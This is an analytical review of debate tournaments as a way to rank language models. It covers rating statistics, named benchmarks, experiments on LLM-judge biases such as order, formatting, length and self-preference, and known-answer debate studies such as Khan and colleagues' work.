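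A panel can produce a cycle even if each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the debaters A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle comes from combining the judges' different standards, not from debating styles that counter one another.

Some apparent cycles are due to chance. If three debaters are equally good and each pair meets once, the results have a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle. Having each pair meet five times doesn't lower that chance, because either debater is still equally likely to win the majority. Showing that a cycle is real takes many debates between each pair, enough to distinguish a consistent advantage from luck.

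Moniri and colleagues' results contain no cycle. Their nine models fall into a single order in which each model won more topics than it lost against every model below it. This gives some support to using one strength per model, though mostly because the field was so uneven. GPT-4, for example, beat Llama-2-7b on 24 of the 25 topics. The middle of the order is much weaker evidence, because the winning models there won only about as many topics as some models did when debating themselves. GPT-3.5 beat Llama-2-70b by two topics to one, and Llama-2-70b beat Mixtral by the same score, with 22 draws each time.

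Giving each competitor a single strength also ignores similarities between related models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* lists correlations between competitors' performances among the features that Elo leaves out. Two versions of one model probably use many of the same arguments and miss many of the same points, so an opponent that does well against one will tend to do well against the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues partly address this by building a competitor's strength from several parts. They have used this method to rank AI models together with the tools and software frameworks they work with. In a debate tournament, the parts could be the underlying model and the setting that makes it reason for longer.

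### Ratings that adjust for length and style

The same kind of formula can include features of the speeches. The log of A's odds becomes

(A's strength − B's strength) + p × (difference in length) + q × (difference in formatting)

The program estimates p and q from the whole tournament, so the strengths compare debaters as if they all wrote at equal length in the same format. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking for ordinary chatbot replies. The ranking controls for length, formatting such as headings and bullet points, and loading time, since a user may prefer whichever reply arrives sooner.

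Suppose, for example, that A beats B 64% of the time and that A's speeches are 200 words longer. A's odds of winning are about 1.78 to 1. If an extra 200 words generally multiplies a debater's odds by 1.5, A's adjusted odds are 1.19 to 1. A would then be expected to win 54% of debates at equal length, which means most of its lead was associated with the extra words.

The adjustment is fair when the extra words are padding, but it also deducts credit when a debater spends 200 words answering an objection, which is part of debating well. The effect of length is also hard to isolate. If every model always wrote speeches of its own fixed length, the program could not separate a preference for length from the superiority of the models that write at length. It has to rely on debates in which a model wrote more or less than usual. But a model may write more when it has more to say, so even these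 debates may not separate the effect of length from that of content.

In the speed-camera debate, adjusting for length would help the terse system, perhaps rightly, but it would not show a judge why junctions chosen after a bad year tend to improve. The formula also cannot correct for qualities that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone or a well-placed anecdote. If length is a concern, it is simpler for an organiser to limit it, as Carro and colleagues did with their 100-word turns.

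### Two tournaments from 2024

Moniri and colleagues compared their debate ranking of nine models with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard of June 14, 2024. The two rankings differed on the order of three of the 36 possible pairs, whereas unrelated rankings would differ on about 18. Within each model family, larger and newer models also ranked higher.

Three student volunteers also checked the judge, GPT-4. They read 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b, and their verdicts matched GPT-4's original verdicts 81% of the time. That is better than chance, but 50% is too low a baseline. The larger model won seven topics outright and drew the other 18. If each model won one debate on every drawn topic, the larger model won 32 of the 50 debates, and a volunteer who always voted for it would have matched GPT-4 64% of the time.

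Moniri and colleagues then replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-70b as the judge for all of Llama-2-13b's matches against other models. The winner changed in only one match. GPT-4 had given Mixtral five topics and Llama-2-13b none, whereas Llama-3-70b gave Llama-2-13b eight and Mixtral four. The test also eases the suspicion that GPT-4 favored itself in the original tournament, where it was both the judge and the top-ranked debater. With Llama-3-70b judging, GPT-4 still beat Llama-2-13b by 21 topics to none.

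Swapping seats ensures that neither model gains from its seat. In that limited sense, Moniri and colleagues are right to argue that the game's symmetry makes the design fair however weak the judge is. But swapping does not protect a model from a judge that is biased against its writing style. A judge that always votes for the longer speech, for example, treats both seats alike and produces a consistent ranking with no cycles, but it ranks the models by verbosity.

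BAAI's tournament, FlagEval-Debate, which runs in English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean, tried to deal with this by combining expert reviews with public votes. According to its announcement on Hugging Face, debate experts assess the models' logic, depth of argument and expression, while members of the public vote for the debater they prefer. The BAAI team had criticised Chatbot Arena's voters for rewarding a familiar style over content, and thought expert reviews would balance the same tendency in its own audience.

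The tournament also let companies prepare their models. Of the 13 models listed, five used settings that their makers had tuned for debating, and the BAAI team configured the other eight. The team expected such tuning to improve performance significantly, so a difference in results between two models may come from a difference in preparation.

The BAAI team reported that a few hundred matches were enough to reveal large differences between models, where an arena of separate replies would need many more. Its chart identifies the models only by number. Model 7 had far more wins than the others, and Model 3 had the most losses, but these are raw counts, which depend on how often a model played and against whom. The team withheld the detailed findings until more expert reviews were in, and its announcement gave no figure for agreement with any other ranking. Needing fewer matches would be an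 advantage only if debate separates models by the quality it is meant to test. A judge who cared only about length, for example, could separate a terse model from a wordy one in a handful of matches.

Of the two projects, only Moniri and colleagues' uses agreement with another ranking as evidence. That agreement rules out some failures, since the rankings would have diverged if the judge had voted at random or if the models that did badly had been good at everything except following the format. It is much weaker evidence that the debates measured reasoning rather than style. The nine models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4, and the better ones were probably better at nearly everything, including knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and writing clear prose. A contest that measured any one of these would have produced roughly the same order.

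Chatbot Arena is also a poor independent check because, as Moniri and colleagues concede, its users can be swayed by a convincing manner, just as a weak judge can. If both rankings reward fluent writing, they will agree partly for that reason. It would be more useful to compare models that differ in reasoning but write equally well, or the reverse. The largest tournament discussed here includes some pairs that nearly fit this description.

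### The LLM Debate Benchmark

The developer Lech Mazur runs the LLM Debate Benchmark, whose June 2026 snapshot has ratings for 35 models based on 3,138 debates. Each debate lasts ten turns, and a panel of LLM judges decides the result. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks and makes it possible to see how far the judges agree.

The judges agreed on 58% of verdicts when ties counted as verdicts, and on 85% when only clear wins counted. Agreements on a winner therefore made up 85% of the comparisons in which both judges named one, but at most 58% of all comparisons. This means both judges named a winner in at most about 68% of comparisons (58 divided by 85). In the other 32% or so, or more, at least one judge called a tie.

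The judges' 85% agreement on clear wins is respectable, since judges choosing at random would agree on half of them. If each judge recognised the better performance independently and equally well, 85% agreement would correspond to each being right about 92% of the time. That independence is doubtful because language models learn from much the same text, and judges with the same taste would agree even if that taste were poor. The judges agreed less about how decisively a debater had won. The correlation between their margins was 0.43, so one judge's margin accounts for about 18% of the variation in another's.

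The top two models had ratings of 1767.8 and 1703.9. On the chess scale, this 63.9-point gap gives the leader a 59% chance of beating the runner-up. (If the ratings used powers of e instead of 10, it would be 54%.) An edge of this size matters over many debates but is hard to detect in a few. In five debates, the weaker model would win the majority about a third of the time.

An organiser needs roughly 240 independent debates with a clear winner to tell a 59% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence. If the true rate is 59%, that many debates give an 80% chance of a result so lopsided that equal models would produce one less than 5% of the time. If a third of debates ended in ties, the organiser would have to stage about 360. Repeated debates on the same motion aren't fully independent, since a model may use the same arguments each time, and adding judges doesn't increase the number of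 debates.

Thirty-five models form 595 pairs. If Mazur's debates were spread evenly, each pair would have met about five times, which is far too few to show which model is better. Bradley-Terry ratings therefore use each model's results against all the others, about 180 debates per model. Under an even schedule with only wins and losses counted, the standard error of the gap between two ratings would be at least about 37 points. The 95% range for the gap between the top two models would then run from about 8 points in the runner-up's favour to 136 in the leader's. More matches between close rivals would narrow that range. But using results against other opponents assumes that one strength per model is enough to predict who wins, and five meetings per pair are far too few to test that assumption.

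### More reasoning and more entertainment

Some of the models appear in Mazur's table twice, once with an ordinary setting and once with extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at greater length before it writes. This is nearly the comparison that the 2024 tournaments lacked. The underlying model is the same, and presumably so is most of its knowledge and style. If the ratings measured reasoning well, extra reasoning should raise them noticeably. The increases were small:

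| Comparison in the June snapshot | Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated one wins | Clear wins needed to confirm the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top model and runner-up | 63.9 | 59% | about 240 |
| GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning | 56 | 58% | about 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended reasoning | 19 | 53% | about 2,600 |
| Grok 4.20 with and without extended reasoning | 10 | 51% | about 9,500 |

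The last two columns follow from the gaps on the chess scale, using the same standard of confidence as before. Confirming Grok 4.20's gain through direct matches would take about three times as many debates as the whole benchmark contains.

All three models improved with extended reasoning, but this is only weak evidence that debate rewards reasoning, since all three would improve one time in eight if the setting made no difference. The average gain is 28 points, and with the standard error estimated above, the plausible range runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 70. The results therefore don't establish that extended reasoning helps, but they don't rule out a large effect either. The uncertainty is even greater for a single model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 19 points, which is compatible with a true gain of 80 or 90.

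If the effect really is small, the judges may be failing to notice better reasoning, or noticing it but giving more weight to other things. The difference between the settings may also be small because a model can reason in the ordinary setting too, and ten turns give it some room to develop its case as it writes. Another possibility is that the motions don't benefit much from longer reasoning. If a model is relying on stock arguments, thinking for longer may only change their order, and the problem might then be the motions rather than the judges. It would help to know how much the same settings improve the same three models on difficult problems with known answers. If the gain there were large and the gain in debate negligible, that would be good evidence that these debates measure something other than reasoning.

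Mazur's judges also assessed how entertaining the debaters were, and the four top-rated models were the four they found most entertaining. If the two qualities were unrelated, the chance of the same four out of 35 models leading both lists would be 1 in 52,360.

An entertaining style may win votes, because a judge asked for an overall verdict may mistake vivid prose for a strong argument. The influence could also run the other way. It is entertaining to watch a debater find a hole in its opponent's case, and a judge that has just decided who won may rate the winner higher on everything else. It is also possible that neither quality affects the other, and that the most capable models are better at both arguing and writing.

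If readers who don't know the results rated the debates for entertainment, their ratings couldn't be influenced by who won. But those ratings wouldn't show whether style wins votes. To test that, researchers would have to rewrite the leading models' speeches in plain prose, keep every argument, and give both versions to new judges. If the plain versions won just as often, the models' arguments would be enough to explain their high ranking.

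## Experiments on the judges

A tournament result depends on the debaters, the motions, the wording and the judges. Experimenters can separate these effects by giving many judges the same text, or by changing one feature of a text and checking whether the verdict changes. Most of these experiments study LLM judges, which are cheap and can reread a debate with no memory of the first reading.

### Agreement with human raters

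*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 language models with people as judges of debate speeches. The 631 speeches averaged about 600 words, and each supported a motion. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and older computer programs produced the rest. For an earlier project, 15 people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side. The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters.

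One of the study's two measures was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. By this measure, some models agreed with an individual rater about as well as another person did, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 agreed even more closely. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly indicates its size.) The other measure was whether a model put the speeches in the same order as the average of the 15 raters. Larger models generally did better at this, with a marked jump at about seven billion parameters, but o3, a much more advanced reasoning model from OpenAI, still did poorly.

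The measures can diverge because a judge may rank speeches correctly and still mark them harshly. The large Qwen model gave the human speeches about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. Other strong judges did much the same. This wouldn't change who wins a debate between a good speaker and a bad one, but it would exaggerate the gap in a contest scored by points.

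Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on the same topics. Five of the best judges, from different model families, all rated these above the human experts' speeches. Favouritism toward models from the same family can't fully explain this, since Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 were among the five. But nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches, and the two sets differed in form. The human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. In Llama 3.3's explanations of its scores, coherence and clarity most distinguished the GPT-4.1 speeches. The judges may therefore have been responding to the difference between written and spoken language as much as to the quality of the arguments. The comparison also covers only opening speeches, so it doesn't test how well the judges assess rebuttals.

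### People who changed their minds

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used records of whether arguments changed people's views, rather than people's ratings of speeches. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same post, with one reply that changed the poster's view and one that did not. Eight models played the original poster and judged separately whether each reply had changed "their" view.

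The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the people.

Chen and colleagues then identified which features of a reply were associated with persuasion. In the table, a number above 1 means the feature was associated with higher odds of persuasion, and a number below 1 means lower odds.

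| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no reliable effect) |
| Lists and bullet points | 1.06 (borderline) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (no reliable effect) | 0.90 |

The third row shows the clearest contrast. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. The two figures for formatting are almost identical, although the paper describes the models as more responsive to it. The effect of formatting is statistically reliable only for the models, but the analysis of the models pooled the verdicts of all eight and so had far more data.

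Purely emotional replies, which made up only 1% of the total, persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of models. Models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as professional expertise or a cited authority.

Low agreement with the posters doesn't by itself make a model a bad judge of reasoning, since a stubborn poster can reject a sound argument and one who was already wavering can accept a poor one. The preference for familiar vocabulary is more worrying. In the speed-camera debate, the decisive objection is about unlucky junctions, which the case for the cameras never mentions, so a judge that marks down replies for leaving the original framing may mark down that objection.

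The wording of the judge's instructions also made a large difference. All eight models were harder to persuade when they had to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers than when they judged as the poster. For the same arguments, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate of wrongly accepting a reply fell from 38% as the poster to 9% as an observer, while its rate of wrongly rejecting one rose from 8% to 38%.

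### Better points or better wording

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied a setting much closer to debate, in which two advocates argue a legal case and a judge decides it. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed, so that competent lawyers could defend either side. Four models wrote the arguments. Twenty AI judges decided the cases, and some of these were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

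Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so a judge that considered only the case itself would have picked each advocate about half the time. None of the 20 judges did this. The strongest advocate, usually GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, usually GPT-4o, between 63% and about 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

A stronger advocate may think of better points or may present the same points more convincingly. To separate these two effects, Suttle and Lillis had a model debate a copy of itself. One copy saw only the facts of the case, while the other also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Since the same model wrote both sides, they should have differed mainly in content. Suttle and Lillis tested all eight pairings of two advocates and four judges, with about a hundred debates for each.

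The informed copy won more often in all eight tests, taking between 51% and 68% of the debates. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. If the summary made no difference and the tests were independent, the informed copy would win more often in all eight once in 256 times. The tests shared cases and advocates, so they are weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Across all four judges, the informed copy of GPT-4o won 61% of its debates and the informed copy of GPT-5.1 won 54%. The larger advantage for GPT-4o is consistent with judges responding to content, because a weaker advocate has more to learn from the lawyers.

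So these judges do respond to content, at least a little, but the test can't show that form matters less, because it never varied the form. Another comparison in the study gave every advocate the lawyers' arguments. If GPT-5.1 had been winning mainly by thinking of points that its rivals missed, this should have removed much of its lead. The differences between advocates did shrink for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and the change wasn't significant for any judge. The better advocates may be better at developing a point once they have it, which is a part of reasoning, or they may just write more persuasively.

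The judges also differed in how often they chose the side that made more separate arguments. A small Qwen model with its reasoning switched on chose that side 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro with a small reasoning budget did so only 43% of the time. Replacing one judge with the other could therefore reverse the result of a debate between a system with one good objection and a system with six ordinary points.

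Human experts did not provide a more reliable standard. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them (kappa = 0.116). Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, whereas the LLM judges consistently did.

### Speaking order

Suttle and Lillis also reran the debates between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the two arguments in reverse order. The verdict changed in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-nano's verdicts were therefore about as stable as coin tosses, but it chose the first argument 51% of the time, so an organiser who checked only for an overall preference would have judged it unbiased. Eight of the 20 judges had a consistent preference, three for the first argument and five for the second, so no fixed handicap for the first speaker would suit them all.

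In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five LLM judges two identical replies and found almost no order bias. This is only partly reassuring, because a judge can easily call identical replies a tie, and order is most likely to matter when the replies differ but are nearly equal in merit.

The usual correction is to ask the judge twice, with the texts in both orders, and to record a tie if the verdicts conflict. On a set of pairs in which one text really was better, this lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76%, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. Most real debates cannot be judged in both orders, because a rebuttal has to come after the speech it answers. The organiser has to swap the debaters' sides instead, which changes the speeches as well as the order.

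### Length and layout

Soumik tested length with pairs of replies in which one expanded the other to nearly three times its length without adding facts. To test layout, he gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. A fair judge should call every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted version.

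| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Two human readers looked at 30 of the formatted pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, although two readers are a very small sample.

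The judges could recognise substance. When one reply was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text, they chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Three of them also gave credit for padding. People do this too, though perhaps less. In tests on spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 17.3% in LLM judges and 12.9% in people.

Whatever the judge's preferences, an organiser can remove formatting before the judge sees the speeches and limit their length. Having the judge analyse the replies step by step before deciding reduced the preference for formatting, but did not eliminate it, from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. None of Soumik's strategies reduced the preference for length in every judge. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), which compared LLM rankings of arguments with rankings calculated from argument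 graphs, found that step-by-step instructions with worked examples reduced errors linked to length.

### Confident tone

There is less evidence about tone, and it differs for people and models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. The ChangeMyView posters were also slightly more open to definitive wording, but the models playing them were not. However, *JudgeProfile* (2026) found that an LLM judge's preferences were associated with assertiveness, as well as with depth, breadth and elaboration.

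These results may be compatible, since a reply can be assertive without using words like "certainly". The findings about LLM judges are also correlations, and debaters may sound more confident when they have a better case. A controlled test would take one argument, vary only how sure the debater sounds, and compare the verdicts. An organiser could also correct for any effect of tone by having a separate program rewrite both sides to sound equally measured. That would be unfair to a debater with good reason to be sure, because it would make even a proof sound uncertain.

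### A judge's own model family

A judge that ranks its own model's work first may be biased, or the work may be the best. Even a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one may just be uncertain because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks an equally inferior one from another model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that, without this correction, about 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty.

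*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a different control. For each medical answer, it compares the rank given by the model that wrote it with the rank given by outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the text.

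*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, detected no extra preference for a judge's own model. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own work and nine marked it down. Bias towards related models may be a bigger problem. In another experiment it cites, judges scored only other models' output but still gave models from their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. One proposed explanation is that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A closely related model's text would often be predictable to the judge.

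The usual correction is to exclude judges related to either debater. This is sensible and easy, but if models generally favor one another's prose, it won't protect a human debater or a system that writes differently from other models.

### Restyled arguments and planted fallacies

An experimenter could measure how much fluency affects judges' decisions by giving them the same argument in two wordings. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* comes close to this. Its debates are about detective stories with known culprits. One side accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect, and both use the same facts. The experimenters produced an ordinary version of each debate, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal and left the opponent's speeches unchanged.

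The researchers rewrote speeches in four ways. In the first, the debater made the planned points from the same evidence, but in technical, professional-sounding language. In the second, the debater argued fallaciously, for example by attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim or by assuming that one event caused another because it came first. In the third, the debater presented information early to anchor the reader's judgment. The fourth was wordier but also added a supporting reason, so it wasn't purely a change of style.

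Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved the verdict 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates were 7.2 points for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. Neither was statistically significant, because few people saw each kind of rewriting.

A shift of 8.6 points would give one of two equal debaters 58.6% of the wins. That is worth about 60 points on the chess rating scale, nearly the gap between the top two models in the LLM Debate Benchmark. But the shift is probably larger than ordinary jargon or fallacies would produce, because the experimenters tested the rewritten debates on six language models before recruiting anyone. They kept only the debates that moved at least one model toward the rewritten side and none away from it.

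Of the people who correctly named the rewritten side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of everyone else. Participants named the side after voting, so the difference could arise because noticing a trick protects against it or because people more readily find tricks in a case they have just rejected.

The judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The paper attributes this difference to speaking order, but differences between the stories may explain part of it. The true side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the experimenters never reversed the order within a story.

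Experiments with fallacies on language models go back to LOGICOM (2023), in which one model tried to persuade another while a third moderated. The models of the time often gave in to fallacious arguments, but the debates had no settled answers, so it was hard to say when giving in was a mistake. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) uses questions with objective answers and finds that newer models are good at identifying defects in an argument's structure but remain highly susceptible to distraction and distortion. A debate judge might therefore notice that a conclusion doesn't follow and still be led away from the point at issue by an anecdote. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that even in mathematics, persuasive wording raised the marks that LLM judges gave to wrong solutions, and all 14 judges were susceptible.

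### Panels, rubrics and trained judges

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies by how consistent they make a judge. For each of 650 questions, they collected six answers and showed the judge every pair in both orders. Their main measure is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changed when the order was swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, this was 7% when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 25% when all six came from the same model and so were close in quality.

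Having the judge write its own criteria once for each question, then apply them to every pair of replies, reduced inconsistency by 16%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next. A generic rubric helped much less in Soumik's tests. On ordinary chat questions, scoring replies for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth changed agreement with human verdicts by no more than about two points. Combining such a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the replies raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on these questions from 58% to 69.5%, but did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the worse reply had superficial appeal, the rubric alone lowered Llama 3.3's agreement from 66.5% to 58.5%.

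Soumik also recommends that organisers who can't standardise formatting tell judges to disregard it. This instruction is easy to add, but a biased judge has trouble separating style from substance, so removing the formatting is safer.

Letting judges discuss a case before deciding often made their verdicts worse. Feng and colleagues gave several copies of one model different roles, such as critic and scientist, and had them debate the verdict. For a small Qwen model, inconsistency on the easier pairs rose from 13% to 33%. A larger one did worse on the easier pairs but better on the harder ones.

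Training models specially for judging made five of six more consistent, by 21% to 35% on the hard pairs, and made the sixth less consistent. But most of these were small models that had very poor scores before the training. The best trained judge was still inconsistent on 44% of hard pairs, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro with no special training.

People were inconsistent on 33% of the hard pairs. Different people judged the two orders, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between them and can't be fairly compared with the models' results.

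Panels of separate judges gave modest gains. A panel of three strong models was 2% to 7% less inconsistent than its best member. Sternlicht and colleagues combined judges of debate speeches and found that three weak judges did slightly better together than alone, while combining the strong ones had no effect.

### When judges agree on the wrong answer

Panels disappoint because their members make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put a number on this with items whose correct labels were known. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

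k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. In that experiment r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, or 51 times, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. About half of these shared mistakes consisted of seeing a contradiction where there was none, which is a serious weakness in a judge of arguments.

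Judges can therefore agree often whatever their accuracy. Suppose two judges are each right in 80% of debates. If their errors are independent, they will agree 68% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they will agree every time and still be wrong in one debate out of five. Likewise, the judges' agreement in the LLM Debate Benchmark does not by itself show that their verdicts are correct.

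More capable judges fix part of the problem. They are generally more consistent. In the legal study, reversing the arguments changed between 11% and 18% of the large commercial models' verdicts, and between 22% and 58% of the small models' verdicts. More capable judges are also better at telling a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed hard to sway when given both advocates' arguments, but probably because it could not tell which was stronger. When Suttle and Lillis gave it only an argument against its own earlier decision, it changed that decision 82% of the time, compared with less than 20% for GPT-5.1.

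Greater capability has done less to reduce the preferences that judges share. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge in one study, had the strongest preference for formatting in another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), after higher-tier models replaced the original judges, the panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of seven sets of items. On 83 items that a cheaper judging program had confidently misjudged, the median verdict of three higher-tier LLMs was the same wrong answer 82 times. Many of the judges in these experiments date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but an organiser can't establish that by checking whether they agree with each other.

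Testing the judges requires debates in which the right verdict is known. An organiser could add a few debates like the one about speed cameras to a tournament, wording each motion so that the terse side's one objection refutes it. If all nine judges voted for the fluent side, their unanimity would indicate how strongly judges favour fluency over a decisive objection.

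## Debates about questions with known answers

An organiser who knows the right answer in advance can mark a debate's verdict as right or wrong. When the answer is unknown, nobody can tell whether a judge who voted for the more fluent side recognised a better case or was swayed by style. Knowing the answer doesn't resolve this for a single debate, since a judge may pick the right side for a bad reason. Over hundreds of debates, though, a judge who responds only to style will be right about half the time, as long as the two sides write equally well. If judges do much better than that, they must be responding to some other difference between the true side and the false one.

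### Two scores from the same verdicts

Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the known answer, while a win rate is how often one debater beats another, whichever answer it defends. Either can change without the other changing.

Suppose systems A and B debate 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, then swap sides and debate them all again. Let r be the share of debates that A wins with the right answer, and w the share that it wins with the wrong one. Then

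A's win rate = (r + w) / 2

judge accuracy = (r + 1 − w) / 2

The second formula contains 1 − w because the judge is also right when A loses with the wrong answer. If A wins 90% of the time with the right answer and 40% with the wrong one, its win rate is 65% and judge accuracy is 75%. If A wins 65% of the time with either answer, its win rate is still 65%, but judge accuracy is 50% because the result doesn't depend on whether A has the right answer. With a perfect judge, two equally skilled debaters would each win 50% of the time, and judge accuracy would be 100%.

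Judge accuracy therefore measures how well the whole procedure works, including the rules and the judge, while the win rate compares the debaters. A tournament on motions with no known answer gives only the win rate.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether a judge who lacks vital information can learn the truth from two experts who have that information and disagree. They borrowed the set-up from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Julian Michael and colleagues studied mainly human debaters and found no benefit when language models debated. Khan and colleagues used language models for both debaters, which read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words. The judge, who never saw the story, had to answer a question about it by choosing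 between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Khan and colleagues took their questions from an existing reading test. They kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly but that fewer than half of readers had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the text. The remaining questions had clear answers that were hard to guess.

The two debaters wrote simultaneously, defending their assigned answers over three rounds. Their instructions differed only in which answer to defend. A program marked quotations from the story as verified only if they matched the text word for word, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Speeches were limited to 150 words because LLM judges had favoured longer ones. Khan and colleagues showed LLM judges every transcript twice, with the positions of the two answers swapped.

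In the main test, both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each speech, the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy that had not read the story picked the most convincing draft. Consultants prepared their speeches the same way and could use 300 words each, so the judge read about as much as in a debate. Consultants defended the right answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of LLM judge | Accuracy of human judges |
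|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The LLM judge in the table is also GPT-4-Turbo. It scored 48% without help, no better than guessing, so it evidently hadn't learned the stories in training. It scored 92.5% with the full text, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between those two scores. The human results come from 953 judgments by 21 people on 47 questions, in debates and consultancies.

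Consultancy failed mostly because judges could not learn what the consultant was omitting. They could ask questions, but in 74% of the consultancies that misled them, they never obtained the key evidence. A judge who hears of no contrary passage can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding one. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present any such passage.

The gap in judges' accuracy between debates and consultancies widened when Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by letting them choose among more drafts. Judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more in debates, but it helped a lone consultant more when the consultant had the wrong answer.

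Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Judges were more likely to be right when they were more confident. They were at least 75% sure of their verdict on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

### Ratings for the right side and the wrong side

In the main test, every debater faced its own copy, so the results don't show which model debates best. For that, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament with 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of drafting and revision. Besides an overall rating, each debater received one rating for defending correct answers (C) and another for defending incorrect ones (I). If debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, the chess formula becomes

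P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((I₂ − C₁)/400))

The gap between a debater's two ratings, C − I, is the most direct measure of how much the truth helps it. This gap also predicts how often the judge will be right when the debater faces a copy of itself. The LLM judge's unrounded accuracy of 75.6% corresponds to a gap of about 196 points.

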